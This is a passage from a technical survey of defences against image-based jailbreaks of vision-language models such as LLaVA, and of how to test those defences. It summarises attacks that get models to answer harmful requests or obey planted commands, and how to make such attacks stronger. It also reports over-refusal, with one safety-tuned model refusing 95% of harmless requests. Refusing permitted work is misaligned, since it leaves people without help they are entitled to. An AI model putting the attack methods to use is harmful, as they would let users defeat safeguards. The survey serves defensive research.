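The logic, persuasion and template attacks are text jailbreaks developed for language models. FigStep prints the harmful instructions in an image, and the query-relevant images show harmful content. None of these attacks relies on a perturbed image, so it is unsurprising that the robust encoder hardly helps. Lu and colleagues blame its narrow focus on images and its weak adversarial training. The results support the first criticism but not the second, because these attacks don't test whether the encoder resists perturbations.

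They also conclude that training the projector works better than training the encoder, since projector training alone lowered FigStep's success rate from 36% to 4%, compared with 34% for the robust encoder. This is strange, because a projector that ignores small pixel changes should still pass on printed instructions, and nothing in the projector loss trains the model to refuse them. The new projector may have made the text harder to read. LLaVA's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a general test, fell only from 55% to 53%, but that test can miss a loss of reading ability. After the full training, which did include refusals, FigStep's success rate rose back to 18%.

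Poor reading might also explain a result for another model, mPLUG-Owl2, where a robust encoder lowered FigStep's success rate from 32% to 4% and general accuracy from 65.0% to 58.4%. On a third model, Bunny, a robust encoder left the average success rate unchanged at 26.6%.

ProEAT's clearest advantage is against text jailbreaks. It lets through 8% of the template attacks on LLaVA, compared with 50% for VLGuard and 64% for the robust encoder, probably because it trains on attacked text. It could therefore defend against the typed requests that a robust encoder can't affect. But Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can use only the model's public interface, so their results may not hold for someone who uses the trained weights to compute attacks. The judge that classified the answers was also a LLaVA-based model, which may have made mistakes.

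This training is slow with GCG, which has to search through actual tokens. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) instead perturbs the tokens' embedding vectors, which, like pixel values, can change by small amounts. Its attack makes the response the attacker wants more likely and a refusal less likely.

### Safety fine-tuning with pictures

Safety fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests that come with pictures. VLGuard does this with curated safe and unsafe examples that have explicit labels. In the comparison on LLaVA, it stopped every attack that used visible content, and it protects against such attacks far better than a robust encoder does. On MM-SafetyBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 29% to 0%, while a version of ProEAT with additional training data reached 1%.

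VLGuard can also make a model much less useful. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites results by Rong and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with VLGuard. The model's refusal rate for harmless requests on the MOSSBench test rose from 21% to 95%. Another method, Think-in-Safety, raised it to 64%. A model that refuses 95% of harmless requests will also rarely give harmful answers, but few people would want to use it. Lu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for VLGuard, so their comparison doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, the model lost in reaching its low success rate.

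*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports a better balance for its own fine-tuning, which covers requests to locate something in a picture as well as ordinary questions about pictures. When tested on a field left out of the training, the original model refused 45.7% of harmful questions but only 4.9% of harmful requests to locate something. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 68.9%, so the training carried over to new content. In the fields that the training covered, the fine-tuned model refused at most 5.3% of harmless requests.

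The gap between 45.7% and 4.9% shows that a model might not apply its refusals to a new kind of task. Safety fine-tuning therefore has to cover the tasks users will give the model.

Developers can do this training without changing the encoder. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) tunes models on threat-related images by training a small set of weights added to the language model while keeping the encoder frozen. The same procedure should work with a robust encoder in place of CLIP, and it would preserve the encoder's own robustness.

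When the image encoder is an ordinary CLIP model, safety fine-tuning doesn't prevent perturbation attacks, because an attacker with the model's weights can still search for an image that makes a refusal less likely. A robust encoder could make this search harder.

### Filters and corrections while the model runs

A filter on the request can rewrite a suspicious prompt or clean the picture. A filter on the answer can catch instructions for making a bomb whether the request was typed, photographed or hidden behind a perturbation, so it has much broader coverage than a robust encoder. A perturbed picture can't directly affect a filter that reads only the answer's text, but an attacker could still try to make the model word its answer in a way the filter misses.

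BlueSuffix shows that an input filter can work much better against some attacks than others. On LLaVA, it lowered the success rates of the attacks with visible content to 6% and 4%, but that of template attacks only from 69% to 65%. Lu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the text cleaner, which sometimes fails to produce a suitable rewrite. The model's accuracy on LLaVA-Bench also fell, from 54.5% to 49.1%.

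Another option is to describe the picture in words and let the language model judge the description, since it learned to refuse from text. Zou and colleagues note that this loses visual detail. If an attacker perturbs the picture to get a harmless description, a robust encoder could help, provided the description is generated from its vectors. But the encoder could also make descriptions of unperturbed pictures less accurate, as when a model using FARE described the vial in a stock photograph as a box.

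Zou and colleagues' method, ShiftDC, compares the model's hidden states for a request with a picture to those for a text version, and removes the part of the difference that makes the request look safer. Suppose the hidden state has two dimensions, the first running from harmful to safe, and the picture shifts it by (3, 4). ShiftDC removes the 3 and keeps the 4, which carries other information about the picture. They tested it on five vision-language models and report refusals at least as good as those of the underlying language model, with no loss of visual ability.

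ShiftDC needs no retraining, but it depends on the language model already refusing harmful requests in text. LLaVA's language model often complies with such requests, so moving its hidden states back to where they would be for text input does not fix those failures.

### Random noise and image purification

A perturbation is a precise pattern, so a developer can try to disrupt it by adding random noise to every picture before encoding. Malik and colleagues tested uniform and Gaussian noise on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. The noise hardly changed the answers about clean pictures. For attacked pictures, it raised captioning and question-answering scores from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders.

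Their explanation is that the attack pushes a picture's vectors into an unstable region, and noise moves them back towards the clean picture's vectors. With CLIP, the average cosine similarity between the projected vectors of attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. With AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning, it was about 0.95 at every noise level. A robust encoder already keeps an attacked picture's vectors close to the clean picture's, so adding noise brings only small gains.

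The researchers also tried an attacker who knows that the developer adds noise. This attacker looks for a perturbation that does damage on average over many random draws $n$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_n\left[L(x + \delta + n)\right]$$

The noise still helped considerably, but Malik and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers. They recommend noise only against attackers who don't know the random values. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can turn the noise off.

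A user can also send the same picture repeatedly and get new noise each time. If a jailbreak image works in 10% of tries and each try is independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 20 tries is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Noise is better suited to protecting an honest user who looks at someone else's picture once. Malik and colleagues measured the effect of noise on captions and answers to ordinary questions, so its effect on jailbreak images remains uncertain.

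In a common version of purification, the developer adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to reconstruct a clean one. This should remove the perturbation along with the noise, so the encoder receives a cleaner picture than it would if the developer only added noise. Malik and colleagues mention earlier work that applied this method to jailbreak images, but they don't compare it with their own defence.

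Purification requires running a second model on every picture, and the reconstruction may change small details such as the writing on a label. BlueSuffix includes a purifier for images, but its scores on LLaVA don't measure how well purification works, because the attacks in that comparison contained no perturbation to remove. Neither noise nor purification should do much against a harmful request printed in the picture, as long as the words remain readable.

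### Combining a robust encoder with safety training

A robust encoder and safety training should complement each other, since the encoder reduces the harm that a perturbation adds and safety training can lower the baseline. In the test with 40 requests at 16/255, LLaVA gave 24 harmful answers with CLIP, including a baseline of 12, and 15 with FARE. If safety training eliminated 11 baseline answers in either model and changed nothing else, the totals would be 13 with CLIP and 4 with FARE. Using both defences would then prevent 20 harmful answers, the sum of the 9 prevented by FARE alone and the 11 prevented by safety training alone.

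Safety training and a robust encoder would probably interact. Safety training leaves more refusals for a perturbation to overturn, which would make a robust encoder more valuable. But it may also make each refusal harder to overturn, in which case the encoder would add less protection.

Lu and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle this, because they applied the robust encoder and the safety training to separate copies of LLaVA. Malik and colleagues did combine a robust encoder with language model training, but they trained the model on correct answers to ordinary questions, not refusals, and this training made little difference to the number of toxic outputs.

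They also combined robust encoders with changes to the prompt, such as a warning that the image may be perturbed. Under their strongest attack, these changes improved captions only marginally with ordinary CLIP, but gave a further gain with a robust encoder. A warning may help only if the vectors still contain enough of the real picture for the language model to use. The same might be true of safety training, but we can't tell from captions.

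The order of the two steps may also matter. A model that learned from CLIP's vectors to refuse pictures of dangerous objects may fail to recognise those objects after CLIP is replaced with FARE. It seems safer to install the robust encoder first and then do the safety training with it frozen, so that the language model learns refusals from the vectors it will receive.

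## How far the measurements can be trusted and which models they cover

A low harmful-answer rate can come from a good defence, a poor attack or a judge that misses harmful answers. The first two are hard to tell apart, because a failed search for a damaging image doesn't prove that none exists. Most of the results also come from one small family of models and may not hold for newer ones.

### When the search stops too early

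In the planted-sentence test by Schlarmann and colleagues, the attack's success depended heavily on the length of the search. With 10,000 iterations per picture, all 150 attacks on LLaVA with the original CLIP succeeded at 2/255. With 500 iterations, only 89 (59.3%) did, so a test limited to the shorter search would have made an encoder with no defence seem to block about 40% of attacks. Success at 500 iterations also varied with the sentence. The attack planted the insult in all 25 pictures but the command to an email program in only 7.

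At 4/255, every attack succeeded within 500 iterations. A larger budget allows more images that would make the attack succeed, so a short search is more likely to find one. A robust encoder leaves fewer such images, so a search that is long enough for CLIP may be too short for FARE. Even 10,000 iterations, which never produced a successful attack against FARE⁴, might not have been enough. Running 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations against FARE would show whether the success rate levels off, but Schlarmann and colleagues report results for different lengths only for CLIP.

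They also compared two attacks on OpenFlamingo, using 200 samples each from COCO and VQAv2. One was a single attack from earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein, and the other was their newer series of APGD runs. These are the scores at 4/255:

| Attack | COCO, CLIP | COCO, FARE⁴ | VQAv2, CLIP | VQAv2, FARE⁴ | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier single attack | 2.9 | 55.6 | 6.5 | 29.8 | 5 h 8 min |
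| Series of APGD runs | 1.1 | 21.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 40 min |

Both attacks reduce CLIP's caption score to almost nothing, so a researcher who tested only CLIP would think them about equally strong. With FARE⁴, the earlier attack leaves the score more than twice as high as the newer one does. An attack that breaks an undefended model may therefore be too weak to test a defended one. The newer attack was also much faster, so a weak test isn't always due to too little computing power.

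Malik and colleagues found a similar gap on LLaVA. At 8/255, their FARE encoder scored 48.6 on COCO after a single APGD run per picture and 17.9 after the stronger series of attacks.

Researchers can detect some weak searches with little effort. An attack with an unlimited budget should almost always succeed, so failure suggests a weak search. A drop in toxic outputs at a larger budget, like the one with VisualAdv and the original CLIP, also suggests one. Researchers can address this by starting the search at 64/255 from the best image found at 16/255. If the search keeps the best image so far, the attack's own loss can't end up worse than it was at the smaller budget.

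### Attacks that take the defence into account

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the search to get around it, for example by averaging over the developer's random noise. A test without adaptive attacks measures only how well the defence works against attackers who don't know about it.

An adaptive attacker would at least compute the image using the robust encoder's own weights. Schlarmann and colleagues did this in their test with 40 requests, making a separate image for each encoder. Malik and colleagues' test of toxic language was also white-box. Hossain and Imteaj's HADES test was not adaptive, since they computed the images on MiniGPT-4 and then used them on LLaVA. The HADES test in *Robust-LLaVA* and the comparison by Lu and colleagues used no perturbed images, so they can't show how the encoders respond to an adaptive attack.

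Adapting an attack to a model takes more than using that model's weights. Schlarmann and colleagues ran VisualAdv as Qi and colleagues had proposed it, and they write that improving such attacks was beyond the scope of their paper. An attacker who makes an image for a single request could aim for an answer that begins by agreeing to help and restart the search from several images. The attacker could also start from a heavily perturbed image that already works and gradually reduce the perturbation. These changes require no more access than the attacker had in the two white-box tests.

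If a defence only hides gradients, all gradient-based attacks may fail against it. Malik and colleagues tried two attacks other than APGD on their adversarially tuned model and found similar robustness. But both are variants of a method by Carlini and Wagner that also follows gradients, so the similar results are only weak evidence that the defence does more than hide gradients. A random-search attack would be a useful addition because it needs no gradients. Croce and Hein's set of attacks includes one, but Schlarmann and colleagues used only the set's two APGD attacks in their classification tests.

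The gradient-based attacks that succeeded on captions are better evidence against hidden gradients. They don't show that VisualAdv searches well, because VisualAdv has a different objective and uses much larger budgets.

### Who or what judges the answers

A person can judge whether an answer would help someone do harm, which is practical for small tests. The test by Schlarmann and colleagues produced 480 answers (40 requests, three encoders and four settings), which one person could read in a day or two. People disagree about borderline answers, such as a vague description of how a fraud works, so at least two people should label a sample independently, without knowing which encoder produced each answer.

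For larger tests, researchers often use a classifier, such as Detoxify in the test by Malik and colleagues. Their main count includes six attributes, but in 13 of 15 cases it is identical to the count for general toxicity alone, and in the other two it is higher by one. The result therefore depends almost entirely on one score. Some of the rarer attributes give a different picture, as these counts at 64/255 show:

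| Encoder in LLaVA | Any attribute | Severe toxicity | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 503 | 25 | 20 |
| FARE⁴ | 299 | 27 | 22 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 422 | 13 | 24 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 272 | 14 | 19 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 252 | 15 | 18 |

FARE produces fewer toxic outputs than CLIP overall, but slightly more threats and severely toxic outputs. No encoder clearly reduces threats at this budget. The counts for threats and severe toxicity are small, so the differences may be chance, but a large fall in the total doesn't mean that every kind of toxic output became rarer.

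Language models can judge whether an answer complies with a request, which is closer to what safety tests need to measure. Beaver-7B did this in the HADES tests. Such a judge makes two kinds of mistake, and both affect the measured rate. If it recognises a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, a true rate of $p$ becomes

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose $s$ is 90%, $f$ is 10%, and a robust encoder lowers the true rate from 40% to 30%. The rate measured by the judge then falls from 42% to 34%, a drop of 8 points instead of 10.

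The judge's errors matter more if they differ between encoders. A model that can't read a printed request may write a rambling answer that repeats some alarming words from the prompt. If the judge flags 20% of that model's harmless answers and only 10% of the other's, the measured rates are 42% and 41%, and the improvement almost disappears. If the judge instead misses harmful answers because they are garbled, the encoder looks safer than it is. Researchers can correct for these errors by having people label a sample of each model's answers, estimating $s$ and $f$ separately for each model, and solving the equation for $p$.

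A judge that also sees the picture has another weakness. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* that small perturbations can make vision-language models score images higher for quality or safety. Their judges rate images, not written answers, so the result matters here only if the judge sees the attacked image along with the answer. It seems safer to give the judge only the text, adding a description of the clean picture when the answer makes no sense without it.

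### Mostly one model

The evidence on jailbreak images comes almost entirely from LLaVA. Schlarmann and colleagues and Malik and colleagues both ran VisualAdv on LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023. Hossain and Imteaj also tested a version with Llama-2-13B. OpenFlamingo appears in the captioning and question-answering tests, but its language model also has only 7 billion parameters. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA only on clean pictures.

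Vicuna-7B has a high baseline harm rate, so these results are a poor guide to how much a robust encoder would help a newer language model that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

According to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), CLIP is still the main testbed for zero-shot robustness because so many systems reuse its frozen image encoder without further training. A result about CLIP can therefore apply to all of these systems, but it is weaker evidence about models whose encoders have a different design or were trained further.

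The choice of test images is another limitation. Most tests change an ordinary photograph by a bounded amount per pixel, but natural images vary in other ways. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object) and question answering. Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. This agrees with the large losses that Malik and colleagues found in fog and low contrast, and suggests that using a robust encoder may reduce performance more than clean benchmark scores indicate.

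### Whether robust encoders would fit newer models

Alibaba trained the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model it released in 2025, together with the language model. A robust CLIP wouldn't fit, so developers would have to apply FARE to the model's own encoder, as Schlarmann and colleagues suggest. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* reports the closest test, on a robot-control model. Lu and colleagues also tested a robust encoder in mPLUG-Owl2, but their attacks contained no perturbations.

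Other models keep the encoder frozen but don't use CLIP. Google's Gemma 3, also from 2025, uses a version of SigLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and texts with a different loss. FARE should be easier to apply to such models because the encoder doesn't change while the rest of the model trains. But SigLIP has no class token, the summary vector that FARE's loss compares, so developers would have to compare the patch vectors or another summary vector. Including the patch vectors didn't help with CLIP, but it might help with a differently structured encoder.

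InternVL3, another open model from 2025, cuts large pictures into tiles and encodes each one separately. A robust encoder could process tiles in the same way as whole pictures, but the attacker could change many more pixel values. Twelve tiles of 448 by 448 pixels contain about 7.2 million values, 21 times as many as LLaVA-1.5 receives. The encoder would also have to withstand the attack on every tile. If the attack on each tile had a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, at least one of the twelve would succeed about 11% of the time. Neither Schlarmann and colleagues nor Malik and colleagues tested a model with tiles.

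Some models have no separate image encoder. Fuyu-8B, which the company Adept released in 2023, sends each image patch through a single linear layer and straight into the language model, so there is no encoder to replace with a robust CLIP. Developers could treat the first few layers of the language model as the encoder and train them to keep their output stable, but those layers also process the user's words, so the training might change how the model responds to text. Adversarial training of the whole model is possible in principle, but it failed when Malik and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with a fragile encoder. It would probably have to begin much earlier, when the model is first trained on images.

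For a closed commercial model, outsiders often don't know which encoder it uses or how the company trained it. They can measure how often the model refuses, but a high refusal rate could come from safety training or filters rather than the encoder. For example, the good results of GPT-4-Vision and Claude 3 in *MultiTrust* don't show how their encoders handle perturbations, because the harm in those images was in the visible content. Perturbed images computed on another model may fail because the two encoders differ, so their failure wouldn't show that the closed model's encoder is robust. A developer with access to the weights could run a white-box test and publish the perturbation budget, the length of the search and the baseline harm rate with the result.

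### A test that could separate the effects

A better test would compare two copies of LLaVA, one built on the original CLIP and the other on AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size. Researchers would train both with the same settings and on the same data, including the same examples of refusal. They would repeat the training three times for each encoder. If two runs with the same encoder differed by 8 points, a 10-point difference between encoders in a single run would be weak evidence that the encoder caused it.

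Each model would then receive the same harmful requests in six forms:

| Text | Picture | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | None | Refusal in the language model |
| Full request | Harmless photograph | Baseline harm rate |
| "Please answer the question in the picture" | The request in print | Harm from visible content |
| Full request | The photograph perturbed at 4/255 | Harm under a hidden attack |
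| Full request | The photograph perturbed at 16/255 | Harm under a visible attack |
| Full request | The photograph perturbed at 64/255 | Harm under a very visible attack |

For the last three, the researchers would use each model's weights to compute a new image for each request, and lengthen the search until the success rate stopped rising. They would subtract the baseline to find how much harm the attack caused. They would also ask each model to copy out the printed requests, to check that it can read them, and send it harmless requests on similar subjects, to see whether it refuses too much.

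The number of requests depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harmful-answer rate from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. With $\psi$ for the share of requests that one model answers and the other refuses, and $\delta$ for the difference of 0.10, the standard approximation for paired answers is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi} + 0.842\sqrt{\psi - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

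The result depends strongly on how often the models disagree:

| Answered only with CLIP | Answered only with the robust encoder | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 20% | 10% | 234 |
| 28% | 18% | 359 |

In the last row, whether one model answers a request is independent of whether the other does, so a paired test would need about as many requests per model as a test with separate requests for each. The third row's assumption seems reasonable, though a small pilot would give a better one. If the third row is right, a test with only 40 requests would detect the fall about one time in five.

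Judging errors increase the number of requests needed. With a judge that recognises 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the measured difference shrinks to 8 points and the models seem to disagree on 37% of requests instead of 30%, so 454 requests are needed instead of 234. Improving the judge may therefore take less effort than collecting more requests.

With 460 requests, six forms and two encoders, each round of training would produce 5,520 answers, or 16,560 over three rounds. A model would have to judge most of them, with people checking a random sample from each encoder. Computing the images would take the most computing power, because each round needs 2,760 separate attacks, so researchers with fewer resources might drop one of the budgets.

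They should also decide in advance which comparison matters most, such as the total harm rate at 16/255. If the encoders made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.
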